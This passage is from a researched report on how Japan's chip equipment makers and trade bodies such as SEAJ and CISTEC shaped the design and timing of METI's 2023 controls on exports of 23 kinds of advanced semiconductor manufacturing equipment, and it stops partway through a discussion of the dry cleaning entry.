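# How Japan's chip equipment industry influenced the design and timing of export controls

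## How does Japan write a chip equipment control, and who speaks for the equipment makers?

Japan is one of the main sources of chipmaking machines, along with the United States and the Netherlands. Since 23 July 2023, companies have needed a licence from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) to export any of 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment from Japan. METI revised the rules in 2024 and 2025. SEAJ's *学生のためのランチョンセミナー* (2026), a presentation to students by the Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan, puts Japanese-made machines at about 30% of the world market. It ranks Tokyo Electron fourth and Screen seventh among the world's equipment makers in 2024.

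*Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) traces the rules to October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Washington then asked Japan and the Netherlands for similar restrictions. CISTEC, a body of exporting companies, reports in its summary of the draft, *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), that Japan's minister at the time, Yasutoshi Nishimura, denied that Japan was aligning itself with the American rule when he announced the draft on 31 March 2023. He called the measure Japan's own, meant to keep advanced chips out of military use and aimed at no particular country.

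Neither account gives the equipment makers much of a role. They had reason to want one, because the wording of a control determines which machines they can ship without permission. How much influence they had depends on who can change each text and when companies can reach the people who write it.

### The machines and their makers

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a thin disc of silicon, the wafer. Deposition machines lay down a film. Coating machines spread a light-sensitive liquid, called resist, over the wafer. Lithography machines project a circuit pattern from a plate, the photomask, onto the resist. The coating machines usually also develop the pattern after this exposure. Etching machines cut away the material that the resist leaves bare. Cleaning machines remove particles and residues between steps. Mask inspection machines look for defects in the photomask, because a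 flaw there can repeat on every chip.

METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), the ministry's outline of the amendment, divides the 23 items into eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for inspection and annealing (heat treatment). Coating machines fall under lithography. Several entries concern extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns.

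| Company | What it sells | Nearest entries among the 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | Coating and developing, etching, deposition and cleaning machines | Coating and developing machines designed for EUV; entries in etching, deposition and cleaning |
| Screen | Mainly wafer cleaning machines | The cleaning entries, among them machines that treat a wafer's surface before drying it |
| Lasertec | Inspection machines for EUV masks and for the blanks from which they come | The single inspection entry |
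| Nikon | Lithography machines | Argon fluoride immersion lithography machines |

One can infer only the nearest control from a maker's product line, because a list control applies to machines that meet a published specification. A maker may ship one model without a licence but need one for its successor.

The lithography entry shows how much can hang on a number. In the draft that Nakagawa and colleagues translate, it covers machines with a light source of 193 nanometres or more for which

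0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture ≤ 45.

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. At 193 nanometres the condition requires an aperture of at least 1.07. A lens working in air cannot exceed 1, so the entry covers only immersion machines, which put water between lens and wafer. A typical immersion machine, with an aperture of 1.35, scores about 36. A good dry machine, at 0.93, scores about 52, which is above the limit of 45, so it is not controlled. If METI had set the limit at 55, Nikon would have needed licences for this class of machine too.

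### The layers of a control

The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 is the top layer of Japan's export control rules. Article 48 requires a licence for exports of listed goods, and Article 25 does the same for technology. A cabinet order under the Act, the Export Trade Control Order, lists the goods by broad class, and a parallel order covers technology. The goods ordinance, one layer below the cabinet orders, gives the technical specifications. Notices, the lowest layer, define the ordinance's terms and set licensing procedure, including the rules for bulk licences.

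Only the Diet, Japan's parliament, can amend the Act, and a cabinet order needs the whole cabinet, but METI can amend the goods ordinance and the notices on its own authority. That was enough in 2023 because, as Nakagawa and colleagues explain, the cabinet order already listed equipment for making or testing semiconductors. METI could add items under that entry by amending the ordinance, which raised the number of controlled equipment categories from 10 to 33. Technology for designing or making the new items came under control almost automatically, because another article of the ordinance already referred to the one METI was expanding.

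*Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, translates three key documents that METI issued on 23 May 2023. The ordinance determines whether a machine needs a licence, but a good part of the burden depends on the notices, which help determine how much time and paperwork a licence takes. An individual licence covers one transaction, while a bulk licence lets an approved exporter ship repeatedly. According to CISTEC's summary, METI opened bulk licensing for the new items to 42 destinations. Nishimura put the number of countries outside that arrangement at about 160, including China. Nakagawa and colleagues add that exporters could in principle still obtain a narrower bulk licence for those countries, covering a continuing relationship with one customer.

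A company unhappy with a control can therefore ask for a higher threshold in the ordinance, a narrower definition in a notice, or an easier licence for the same machine. The last two attract little outside attention, and the ministry can grant them without admitting that it was wrong to list the item.

### From first contact to entry into force

| Step | What the industry can do | What the public can see | The 23-item rule |
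|---|---|---|---|
| Private contact | Supply technical facts, object, propose limits | Very little, unless someone publishes a letter or an official mentions the talks | In progress by 31 March 2023 |
| Advisory subcommittee | Speak through a member or observer | Reports, membership lists and bare summaries of meetings | Relevant report: June 2021 |
| Public comment | File an opinion on the draft | The draft and METI's response; some authors also publish their comments | 31 March to 29 April 2023 |
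| Promulgation | Ask how to read the final text | The ordinance, the notices and METI's outline | 23 May 2023 |
| Entry into force | Apply for licences, ask for later changes | The rules, but not the reasoning in individual licence cases | 23 July 2023 |

The private step is the hardest to study and may well matter most. On the day he released the draft, Nishimura said that METI was talking with companies and had heard that the effect on them would be limited. So METI had talked with companies before the public could read the draft. His remark does not show which companies spoke, whether they saw draft specifications, or whether METI changed anything in response.

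Industry bodies regard such contact as normal. CISTEC's *産業構造審議会安全保障貿易管理小委員会中間報告について（意見）* (2019), a letter that four other trade bodies, but not SEAJ, co-signed, accepted that METI's advisers had met behind closed doors that year. It asked METI to share its concerns with industry and universities alongside future deliberations, as the ministry had done before it revised the Act in 2009 and 2017.

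Those advisers form the subcommittee on security export control, part of METI's Industrial Structure Council. The subcommittee supplied a general principle for the 2023 rule but published nothing that specified which machines to control. In June 2021 it recommended cooperation among a few countries that hold a technology and share policy aims, and CISTEC saw the 23 items as a first step in that direction. The subcommittee's next report came in April 2024. CISTEC's *産業構造審議会 安全保障貿易管理小委員会の中間報告まとまる* (2024) dates the first of the five meetings behind that report to November 2023, more than three months after the new equipment controls took effect.

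The subcommittee is more closely involved in drafting other rules. On 7 November 2023, just as the new round of meetings began, CISTEC sent METI a request about the catch-all control, which covers unlisted goods according to their use or user. The subcommittee recommended changes in April 2024, METI opened a public comment period in January 2025, and the revised control took effect that October. The process took almost two years from CISTEC's request, while the 23-item rule took under four months from published draft to entry into force.

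Public comment is the best-documented step. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act normally requires at least 30 days for comments, and the ministry must consider them and publish its response. The timing limits what comments can change, because METI already has a complete draft by then. In this case, according to Nishimura, it had also discussed the measure with allied governments and gained a degree of understanding from them, so rewriting an entry could mean reopening those talks.

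### Who sits on the subcommittee

No chip equipment maker appears by name on the available membership lists. Most members are academics. The corporate member came from Toshiba in METI's list for the thirteenth meeting and from Hitachi in its lists for the fifteenth and eighteenth. METI's *産業構造審議会 通商・貿易分科会 安全保障貿易管理小委員会 委員等名簿* for the nineteenth meeting, in April 2026, lists a Sony Group executive in that role. Hitachi comes closest to being an equipment maker, because its subsidiary Hitachi High-Tech makes chip equipment and belongs to SEAJ.

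The associations once had a stronger formal position. An early list, METI's *安全保障貿易管理小委員会 委員名簿*, names a Keidanren representative from the engineering company IHI and a CISTEC representative from Fujitsu as full members. In later lists CISTEC is an observer, and by April 2024 Keidanren and the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry are observers too. The change may not have mattered much, since CISTEC reports that observers could speak on the same terms as members.

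METI's *産業構造審議会 通商・貿易分科会 安全保障貿易管理小委員会（第19回）議事要旨* (2026) summarizes a two-hour meeting in two sentences. It says only that officials explained the current state of export control and its future direction, and that the meeting closed after a discussion. It doesn't record what anyone said in that discussion. A membership list can show who had access, but not whether anyone used that access to argue over an etching specification.

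### The bodies that speak for exporters

SEAJ is the equipment makers' association. Large manufacturers founded it in 1985, and its first chairman was the president of the company now called Nikon. SEAJ's guide, *協会案内* (2021), lists 35 regular members, including Tokyo Electron, Screen's equipment subsidiary, Lasertec and Nikon. The 143 supporting members include the Japanese arms of foreign rivals such as ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research, so SEAJ does not represent only Japanese-owned companies. Total membership had reached 269 by November 2025, according to SEAJ Journal's *新春座談会* (2026).

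Toshiki Kawai, Tokyo Electron's chief executive, has chaired SEAJ since June 2023. Gas Review's *SEAJ Forecasts 30% Increase of Demand for Equipment Production 2024* reported that he had taken the post, and SEAJ's *Market Forecast Report* (2026) still named him as chairman in July 2026. He became chairman after METI had promulgated the 23-item rule, so his chairmanship cannot explain the rule's contents, though Tokyo Electron could already approach METI directly. His chairmanship is more relevant to the later revisions. SEAJ's *Directors As of May 15, 2025* (2025) also lists executives of Screen, Lasertec, Nikon and Canon on the board.

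Export control is a small part of SEAJ's work, most of which concerns market statistics, technology, safety and training. According to the 2021 guide, a trade subcommittee handles it, along with cargo security and the transport of large machines. The guide also lists an equal competitive environment as one of the association's three goals, which is close to the level playing field that exporters ask governments for. SEAJ has worked with METI on other subjects. The ministry commissioned it to run a trade mission to India in 2016, and SEAJ (2025) presented its cybersecurity work to a semiconductor working group in March 2025. SEAJ brought in a lecturer from CISTEC for its export control briefing in 2019.

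CISTEC, the Center for Information on Security Trade Control, is the specialist body on export controls. According to *CISTECの30年の歴史* (Oshida 2018), it was founded in 1989 after a 1987 scandal over illegal machine tool exports. Twenty-six private bodies and other donors provided its endowment, government-linked funds supported its operations, and companies seconded the staff. Its president in January 2025 was Harufumi Mochizuki, a former top civil servant at METI. CISTEC represents exporters, but it also helps them comply and helps METI explain the rules.

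CISTEC's committees hold more than 300 meetings a year, according to its *委員会便り* (2026), and gather industry's views for submission to government. One subcommittee deals with semiconductor equipment and materials. In February 2026, Screen and the vacuum equipment maker ULVAC told it about their experience of inspections. The subcommittee can also write to METI directly. In CISTEC's *個別輸出許可及び特定包括許可制度における保守部品の申請要件を明確化するための改正要望* (2019), it asked two of the ministry's section chiefs to clarify the licensing terms for spare parts, and set its preferred wording beside the existing text of the notice. Such letters are among the best evidence for tracing industry's influence, because they are dated, name their recipients and propose wording that can be checked against the next version of the notice.

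Communication between METI and CISTEC goes both ways. CISTEC's annual report, *2025年度 安全保障輸出管理調査報告書* (2026), records that METI officials joined a working group on problems with the Act from its second meeting. It also credits the reforms that followed the April 2024 report to a process that included close exchanges with CISTEC's committees. This is CISTEC's account of its own usefulness, but the officials' regular attendance is an important fact.

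Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, represents large companies across the economy. Its chairmen during the period of these controls came from Sumitomo Chemical and, from May 2025, Nippon Life Insurance. It has an observer's seat on the subcommittee and broad political access, but equipment specifications are a more natural subject for CISTEC's technical committees.

### Telling influence from agreement

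Companies, METI and Washington could want the same wording for different reasons, so a rule that suits Tokyo Electron is weak evidence that the company influenced it. Showing influence requires a request made before METI settled the text and a later change that closely matches it, down to the item, threshold or destination. No other explanation, whether alignment with the United States, fear of Chinese retaliation or the ministry's own aims, should account for the change better.

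In its comment on the draft, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令案等」に対する意見* (2023), CISTEC praised METI for choosing a list control over an American-style end-use control. CISTEC filed the comment on 28 April 2023, four weeks after the draft appeared. The praise therefore shows that exporters liked the choice, but only an earlier request could show that they brought it about.

Comparison with foreign rules suggests that the likely explanation for a Japanese control differs from item to item. CISTEC estimated that one of the eleven deposition entries covered at least 95% of what the United States had controlled in its own deposition category in October 2022, so alignment with the US rule is the obvious explanation for that entry. The other ten had no counterpart in the American category, so they could reflect METI's own judgement, allied discussions that went beyond the published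 US rule, or advice from companies that knew the machines.

These standards are deliberately strict, and they will miss some cases of influence. If a company persuaded an official in January 2023 to leave a product off the list, there may be no letter, and the draft would contain no deleted line.

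## What did the industry ask for before the 2023 draft?

The equipment makers made their clearest early statement on export controls to Washington. In 2020 the US Commerce Department invited comments on how to control "foundational technologies", a category for mature technologies already in use. SEAJ replied on 9 November.

In SEAJ's *Public comment on ANPRM* (2020), the association's chief executive director, Kiyoshi Watanabe, argued that controls should cover only equipment designed directly for making military products, and technology with military uses. He wrote that most 7- and 5-nanometre chips went into smartphones and other consumer goods, so the technology for making them should stay free of controls. He also opposed controls on anything that other countries had already developed and put to use, because such controls would deter little and could hinder joint research among allies.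 He saw no need for a control if exporters could settle a concern about military use by checking the buyer and the purpose.

In case Washington went ahead anyway, SEAJ asked for a narrow list of items with a high potential for military use, with guidelines and examples to make it easy to apply. It wanted the controls to apply only in cases such as exports to embargoed countries, and never to allies such as Japan. It also asked the department to consult those allies on which technologies to include.

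METI could not have granted most of these requests, because the rule was a US one. The letter is still a good guide to what the makers wanted. METI went against the letter's main argument in 2023, when its export control list included several kinds of EUV equipment, which chipmakers use to make 5-nanometre chips.

That same month Keidanren, CISTEC and other associations made a joint request to METI about a related problem, the extraterritorial reach of American and Chinese rules, which bound companies in other countries. A Japanese exporter could face American penalties for supplying a Chinese customer and a Chinese claim for damages if it stopped. In its annual report of March 2021, CISTEC said Japanese companies were increasingly in difficulty between the two powers.

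Hiroshi Kajiyama, then METI's minister, also sent companies a message in November 2020. According to METI's subcommittee report of June 2021, he told them to examine the risks in their supply chains and to apply to the regulators for licences where necessary, but not to hold back more than export controls required. He also said METI would step in if anyone unfairly pressed them to break up their supply chains. The subcommittee described the message as a response to the companies' general predicament and did not mention the associations' joint request. The request and the message came in the same month and covered the same subject, but that does not establish that one led to the other.

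### What METI's advisers recommended in 2021

The subcommittee preferred joint action by a few countries that hold the technology because it saw faults in larger agreements and in controls by a single country. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on conventional arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, has too many members to agree quickly on new items. Controls by a single country invite others to respond with their own, which makes business harder to predict, and they achieve little if a company elsewhere can sell an equivalent product.

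Recent American measures illustrated the harm to business. In April 2020 the United States added chipmaking equipment to the items whose export to China it controls based on who will use them and for what. In May it extended its foreign direct product rule, which applies American licensing to foreign-made goods produced with American technology, to goods bound for the Chinese company Huawei. The subcommittee cited a press report that put Japanese exports to Huawei at about 1 trillion yen.

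It therefore proposed small groups of countries, one for each field of technology, that would apply common rules and later propose them to the wider regimes. It urged caution about measures by Japan alone, but did not rule them out if the international situation or the technology changed suddenly and the government had considered the diplomatic effects.

The subcommittee gave predictability and a level playing field as reasons for the proposal. Exporters had reason to welcome both, and they were represented at the subcommittee. Tsutomu Oshida, CISTEC's executive director, attended as an observer, and a Toshiba executive was a member. The report therefore can't be read as METI's view before it had heard from industry. The US government is at least as plausible a source of the central idea as industry is, since the subcommittee cited a September 2020 speech in which an American official stressed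 technology diplomacy among like-minded countries.

The report's most concrete benefit for the chip supply chain was a proposed bulk licence for pumps and valves. METI controls certain types because they could help make weapons of mass destruction, but many of those that Japan exports go into chip factories. They made up a large share of the licences that METI's headquarters reviewed, and METI had found almost no risk of diversion. The subcommittee recommended that the bulk licence cover pumps and valves for chip production lines or chipmaking machines at specified customers, even in countries outside the relevant control regimes. Exporters would have to check for themselves that each shipment qualified.

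Like CISTEC's 2019 request on spare parts, this eases licensing while leaving the item on the list. But METI had its own reason to agree, because its officials were spending time on reviews that almost never found anything.

### How October 2022 changed the companies' interests

The American rules of 7 October 2022 targeted Chinese factories that make advanced chips, defined as logic chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer, DRAM memory of 18 nanometres or less, and NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more. Anyone who knew that an item under American jurisdiction would go into such production needed a licence, which the US government would normally refuse.

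Most Japanese machines fell outside U.S. jurisdiction unless they had enough American content. According to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*, the October rules applied the foreign direct product rule to chips but not to chipmaking machines, so the White House kept pressing Japan and the Netherlands to adopt their own restrictions.

The American rules still affected Japanese makers. CISTEC warned in *米国が著しく強化した対中輸出規制についての補足的 QA 風解説（改訂 2 版）* (2022) that a company might ship a Japanese machine to an advanced Chinese factory and then be unable to supply American-made parts to repair it. American employees of a Japanese company could not help export, install, run or maintain such a machine, even if the rules did not cover the machine.

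In November 2022, Tokyo Electron cut its sales forecast for the six months to March 2023 by more than 25%, an estimated 250 billion yen. Asia Times reported that Toshiki Kawai, the company's president, attributed about half of the cut to American sanctions. Japan had not yet imposed any restrictions of its own. The American sanctions likely affected Tokyo Electron because a chip factory needs a complete set of machines, so a Chinese customer that cannot buy the American ones may put off buying the Japanese ones too.

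But the rules also gave Japanese makers a chance to sell to Chinese customers that their American rivals had to turn away. Reuters' *Japan, Netherlands to join U.S. in restricting chip equipment exports to China* (2023) noted that American companies would be at a competitive disadvantage without Japanese and Dutch cooperation. The obvious way to level the playing field was now a new control on Japanese machines, which was less welcome to a company like Tokyo Electron. In the same report, Masahiko Hosokawa, a former head of trade control at METI, said that no one among Japan, the United States and Europe should suffer disproportionately, an argument that American companies could by then make too.

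Refusing any Japanese control was also risky. In *米国による対中輸出規制の著しい強化（22.10.7）のその関連動向* (2022), dated 26 December, CISTEC told exporters that the Commerce Department had asked Japan and the Netherlands to join the American controls, and that second and third rounds of American measures would follow. If those rounds covered Japanese machines directly, exporters would have to deal with officials in Washington instead of METI. Some companies could reasonably prefer a Japanese control to that, even if their first choice was no control at all.

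Meanwhile, SEAJ was helping its members comply with the American rules. At a briefing on 8 December 2022, Yoshihide Ito, a partner at the law firm Mayer Brown, explained the end-use checks, the limits on American staff and the penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Under these rules, an exporter "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and deliberately avoiding the facts also counts as knowledge. An exporter that could not tell whether a Chinese chip factory made advanced chips still needed a licence for many items. The briefing slides contain no request to METI, but the rules they describe help explain why exporters came to dislike this kind of control so much.

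### The hearings with companies

METI had been asking companies about the matter for at least five weeks by then. Ssessments' *U.S. Pushes Japan And Other Allies To Join China Chip Curbs* reports that on 1 November Nishimura told reporters METI was in touch with Washington and "holding hearings with domestic companies based on that". Ryall's *Japan mulls US push to restrict chip exports without harming ties* quotes the same remark. Nishimura did not name the companies. METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2022) records that three days later he said Japan was acting under its own Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act while considering other countries' rules, and declined to describe the diplomatic exchanges.

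By 13 December, Nishimura was saying that METI was checking the effect of the chip curbs with companies and was not hearing of any major impact (investingLive, *Japan's Nishimura will take appropriate measures on chip-related export curbs to China*, 2022). That is hard to reconcile with Kawai's statement a month earlier. METI may have been judging the industry as a whole, or Tokyo Electron may have been less gloomy in private than with its investors. Nishimura also had a reason to play down the damage, since he was discussing export controls with the US Commerce Secretary. But if companies were fighting hard against a Japanese control, they would probably have told METI that the damage was large.

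In late January, a METI official who helped oversee chip companies told Reuters that sales at the affected companies should recover quickly because the market for their equipment was growing. However, in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), a reporter pointed out that China had accounted for 33% of Japanese equipment makers' overseas sales in fiscal 2021, more than any other market.

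The hearings had not reached every company the rule would affect, at least not as talks about a new Japanese control. At the end of January, after press reports that Japan, the Netherlands and the United States had reached a deal, Reuters contacted ten chip-related companies. Its article *Japan's chip equipment makers in the dark about new China export restrictions* (2023) reports that five of them, including Lasertec and Nikon, said they were unaware of any contact from METI about the new restrictions. The other five, including Tokyo Electron, did not respond.

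Lasertec's answer is the most striking because the rule's only inspection entry is the one closest to its business, yet two months before the draft the company said it knew of no contact. This is compatible with Nishimura's account, because METI could have asked companies about the American rules without revealing its own plans. METI may also have spoken mainly to other companies, or Lasertec's spokesperson may not have known about confidential talks.

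On 8 February Akira Amari, an influential ruling-party lawmaker and former METI minister, said that the government had briefed him on the deal but that the parties had yet to settle which machines it would cover. *Japan may opt for milder chip-equipment curbs on China than U.S* (Takenaka and Kelly, 2023) reports that he questioned whether Japan had to match the American rules exactly. He expected governments and the companies concerned to work out what to restrict. If Lasertec or Nikon discussed the wording of an entry with METI before the draft appeared, they probably did so in the seven weeks after his remarks.

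### CISTEC's comments of January 2023

On 1 December 2022, METI and the US Commerce Department invited comments on export control cooperation between the two countries. CISTEC responded with written requests in a Japanese text dated 13 January 2023, eleven weeks before METI published the draft. The English version, *Public Comments Regarding Areas and Priorities for U.S. and Japan Export Control* (2023), is dated 17 January.

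CISTEC did not oppose new controls, but it objected to how the American rules worked. It called the October rules and the requests to allies "sudden and confusing", though it thought they were probably part of an effort to prevent a crisis over Taiwan. American measures often took effect on or soon after the day they were published, so exporters had to decide quickly whether a new rule applied to each order they had accepted but not yet shipped. CISTEC asked governments to share plans for new controls with one another in advance and to make the rules more predictable for exporters. It also wanted an office at the US Embassy in Tokyo where companies could ask about American rules, preferably in Japanese.

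The other complaint was the amount of work the controls required. Under an end-use control, an exporter had to find out what a Chinese factory made, without knowing whether to judge the site building by building, whether the customer would cooperate or how much checking was enough. The foreign direct product rule required companies to trace the technology behind a product and encouraged them to collect declarations from suppliers. A company could do all this and then find that the product was not controlled. CISTEC wanted governments to name the buyers that worried them and to keep end-use controls as a backup for start-ups and unknown companies.

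The industry also wanted Japan to set the rules itself. An exporter that turns down a Chinese order because of American law has difficulty getting its own government's protection if Beijing objects. CISTEC therefore asked Washington to exempt countries that adopted similar controls from the foreign direct product rule, as it had done with the sanctions on Russia. (Washington did exempt Japan when it extended the rule to more chipmaking machines in December 2024.) For the same reason, CISTEC urged Japan to introduce export controls against human rights abuses, which METI's advisers had discussed but postponed. Exporters were already following American and European controls of this kind without a Japanese law to support them.

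In 2020, SEAJ had opposed controls on technology already in use abroad. CISTEC moved some way from that position, accepting that a control might cover mature technology and asking how many generations of advantage it should protect. Because the answer would affect companies' profits, CISTEC asked governments to listen carefully to industry and to help create alternative demand. It also wanted specifications that were clear, but not so detailed that exporters would struggle to classify their products and end up liable for a mistake.

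The US export controls of October 2022 may explain the difference, since exporters could no longer expect to escape controls altogether. But CISTEC represents exporters in many industries, while SEAJ represents the companies whose machines were at stake, so the equipment makers may not have softened their position as much.

CISTEC also thanked METI for an earlier change. Companies had long found Japan's numbering of controlled items awkward because Europe and much of Asia use the European Union's codes. After continued talks with industry, METI let exporters use the EU codes for licence applications from March 2022, but kept its own numbering because of limits in the existing law. This is good evidence that METI listened to exporters on procedure, though the change did not alter which goods needed a licence.

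### Which positions METI already held

| What exporters wanted | Who asked, and when | What METI or its advisers had already said |
|---|---|---|
| Controls agreed with other countries that hold the technology | SEAJ, November 2020, to Washington; CISTEC, January 2023 | The subcommittee recommended this in June 2021 |
| Japanese rules in place of American ones that reach into Japan | CISTEC, January 2023 | The subcommittee criticised such reach in 2021; Nishimura stressed Japan's own law in November 2022 |
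| Warnings about risky foreign buyers | CISTEC, January 2023 | The subcommittee called in 2021 for urgent work on sharing METI's assessments with exporters |
| Freedom for technology used to make civilian chips | SEAJ, November 2020, to Washington | The subcommittee saw a growing potential for military use in semiconductors |
| Notice before new rules take effect | CISTEC, January 2023 | The subcommittee named predictability as an aim but proposed no notice period |
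| A hearing on how many generations of technology to control | CISTEC, January 2023 | Nishimura had announced hearings in November 2022 but did not say whether they covered this |

CISTEC's January comments came a year and a half after METI's advisers had recommended the kind of cooperation that METI chose with the United States and the Netherlands, so the comments can't explain that choice. CISTEC may have helped to persuade the advisers through Oshida, who had a seat as an observer. Some CISTEC staff favoured the result. On 12 March 2023, Masayuki Nakano of CISTEC, speaking in a personal capacity, said he hoped policy would move towards coordination among the three countries.

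There is somewhat better evidence that industry influenced the form of the control. CISTEC complained to METI about end-use controls in January 2023, before the draft, and in April it praised METI for choosing a list control over an American-style end-use control. But in January it had mainly asked for a list of buyers, and METI published a list of machines. METI also had its own reasons. In Reuters' *As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China, some in Tokyo*, a ministry official said in July 2023 that there was no need to single out a country when one could control the item, and that Japan could not sanction countries unless they were involved in a conflict.

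CISTEC made one suggestion about the choice of items that the draft later roughly matched. In January it proposed that governments look at chokepoints, the technologies that countries of concern can't easily replace. In April it welcomed the draft for covering roughly that kind of item instead of everything useful for advanced chips. This timing is consistent with CISTEC having influenced the draft, but according to The New York Times, Washington had been pressing Japan and the Netherlands to limit their exports of advanced technology to China since well before October 2022. CISTEC also hadn't said which machines were chokepoints, and neither its comments nor SEAJ's letter proposed a threshold for any machine. If Tokyo Electron or Screen gave METI a threshold figure before the draft, they most likely did so in the private hearings.

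## Did the 2023 public comments change what was controlled?

The comments changed how METI defined some of the controlled machines, but METI removed nothing from the list. On 23 May 2023 it issued the same 23 items it had proposed on 31 March. CISTEC had filed two papers on 28 April, one about the general design of the control and one that went through the draft entry by entry. The second is better evidence than CISTEC's January comments because in it CISTEC quoted METI's wording and often proposed its own.

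CISTEC commented on 13 of the 23 entries. For four of them, METI's final notice contains a definition or limit that meets at least part of CISTEC's request. These four entries cover wet cleaning, dry cleaning, mask inspection and pellicles, the thin covers that keep dust off photomasks. CISTEC's requests on the other nine had no visible effect on the rules.

### How far the texts can be compared

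The ordinance hardly changed after the public comments. CISTEC's table of the draft and METI's outline of the final rule show the same categories with the same number of items in each. The limit in the lithography formula is 45 in both the draft that Nakagawa and colleagues translated and the final text. The final entries on dry cleaning and carbon hard masks are almost identical to the draft wording that CISTEC quoted. The only difference is that the final dry cleaning entry excludes machines already listed under epitaxial growth, a way of growing crystal layers. CISTEC may have left that exclusion out of its quotation.

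The changes came in the notice. CISTEC had clearly read the draft, because it pointed to a definition about etching and complained that a related term had none. So where it asked METI to add a definition, the draft almost certainly lacked one. The final notice also defines several terms that CISTEC did not raise, but those definitions may already have been in the draft.

METI's replies to the 2023 comments would help explain its choices, but searches did not find them. CISTEC reports that for the 2025 revision of the catch-all control, METI published its replies on the day it promulgated the rule, so CISTEC could compare each reply with its own request. Without the 2023 replies, readers can tell only whether a requested change appears in the rule's text. Many of CISTEC's points were questions, and METI may have answered some of them without amending the rule.

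The replies might also show who else wrote in. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) noted that anyone could comment, so SEAJ, Screen or Tokyo Electron could have asked for the same changes separately. CISTEC did not name the companies behind its points, so the last column of the table shows only whose products a request fits, not who proposed it.

| Entry | What CISTEC asked for | METI's text of 23 May | Who stood to gain |
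|---|---|---|---|
| Single-wafer wet cleaning (ケ) | A definition of "surface modification" | Defined as silylation | Makers of wet cleaning machines, such as Screen and Tokyo Electron |
| Dry cleaning (マ) | Detailed specifications, or deletion | Limited to machines with separate cleaning chambers, with two exclusions | Makers of etching machines, argon cleaning chambers and resist strippers |
| EUV mask inspection (フ) | A limit to defect inspection, an accuracy threshold, and "specially designed" | Limited to defect inspection | Makers of mask measuring machines, more than Lasertec |
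| EUV pellicles (item 17-2) | A definition, and confirmation that components are free | Definition supplied | Suppliers of pellicle films and frames |
| EUV resist coating and developing (ワ) | Confirmation that machines also used with older resists are free | No definition | Tokyo Electron |
| Carbon hard masks (ヰ) | "Compressive stress" in place of "stress" | "Stress" kept | Makers of deposition machines |
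| Selective tungsten and molybdenum (ツ) | A definition, and "physical vapour deposition" in place of "inert gas" | Wording kept | Makers of deposition machines |
| Main deposition entry (レ) | Limits on cobalt plating and barrier films, and two definitions | No narrower limits | Makers of deposition machines |
| Silicon-germanium etching (カ, ヨ) | A definition of "etching selectivity" | Test material specified, term undefined | Makers of etching machines |
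| EUV mask coating and pellicle-making machines (ム, ル) | Confirmation that machines also used for older masks or pellicles are free | No definition | Makers of those machines |

The characters in brackets are METI's labels for the entries. The table omits the thirteenth entry, on lithography machines. CISTEC asked for that entry to include a limit based on overlay accuracy, but METI did not add one in May 2023.

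### The wet cleaning entry

The entry closest to Screen's main business covers machines that clean wafers one at a time with liquid and then dry them after "surface modification". CISTEC warned that this term could cover many treatments, even cleaning with any liquid other than water. On that reading, METI would have controlled most single-wafer wet cleaning machines, whether or not they were used to make advanced chips.

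CISTEC proposed that the notice define surface modification as changing the composition or structure of the wafer's circuit side so that the surface behaved differently. The change would have to be made by ions, heat or chemicals during deposition, exposure or dry etching. Removing particles, metals and other contaminants would not count. In the final notice, METI instead defined surface modification as silylation of the surface.

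Silylation is a chemical treatment that attaches groups containing silicon to a surface and makes it repel water. It matters because drying can destroy very fine structures. As the rinsing liquid retreats, it pulls neighbouring walls together. For liquid between two parallel walls, the pressure is roughly

p = 2γ cos θ ÷ d,

where γ is the liquid's surface tension, d is the gap between the walls and θ is the angle at which the liquid meets them. Water has a surface tension of about 0.072 newtons per metre. If it wets the walls completely, θ is zero, and in a gap of 20 nanometres the pressure is about 7.2 million pascals, some 70 times that of the atmosphere. If silylation raises the angle to 85 degrees, the pressure falls by more than nine-tenths, and the walls are much more likely to stay upright.

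Silylation is a reasonable marker for advanced production because, by the formula, halving the gap between structures doubles the pressure. The treatment is therefore most useful where structures are narrow and close together. A machine that only washes particles off a wafer with chemicals doesn't need it and falls outside the entry under METI's definition.

METI's definition is narrower than the one CISTEC had proposed. A machine that used a chemical to change the surface in some other way, for instance by growing a thin oxide, might have counted as surface modification under CISTEC's wording but does not under METI's. METI didn't take up CISTEC's other suggestions for this entry. It kept the ordinance's word order, which CISTEC had wanted to change to make clearer that cleaning must be the machine's main function. It also didn't clarify whether a cleaning unit built into another machine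 would need a licence.

This is the best evidence so far that exporters influenced the scope of a control. CISTEC identified the term and explained the danger, and METI then defined the term in a way that removed it. But METI may have meant silylation from the start. The ordinance already referred to drying after surface modification, which fits silylation well, and officials could have taken the term from a discussion among specialists who did not need it explained. In that case, the comment led METI to write down a limit it already intended. Exporters still gained, because without a written definition they would have had to apply for licences or risk a violation whenever they were unsure.

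The change suits Screen, but it would also benefit Tokyo Electron, which sells cleaning machines too, and any foreign-owned company that exports them from Japan. How much each company gained depends on how many of its machines have a silylation step.

### Dry cleaning

CISTEC's longest complaint was about the provision on machines with several chambers or stations that remove oxide or contaminants from a surface by a dry process. Such cleaning is common in making ordinary chips. CISTEC pointed out that dry etching machines METI did not mean to control could do this cleaning, as could machines used after the circuits are finished, such as those that cut wafers into chips or bond chips together. It asked METI to add detailed specifications or delete the provision.

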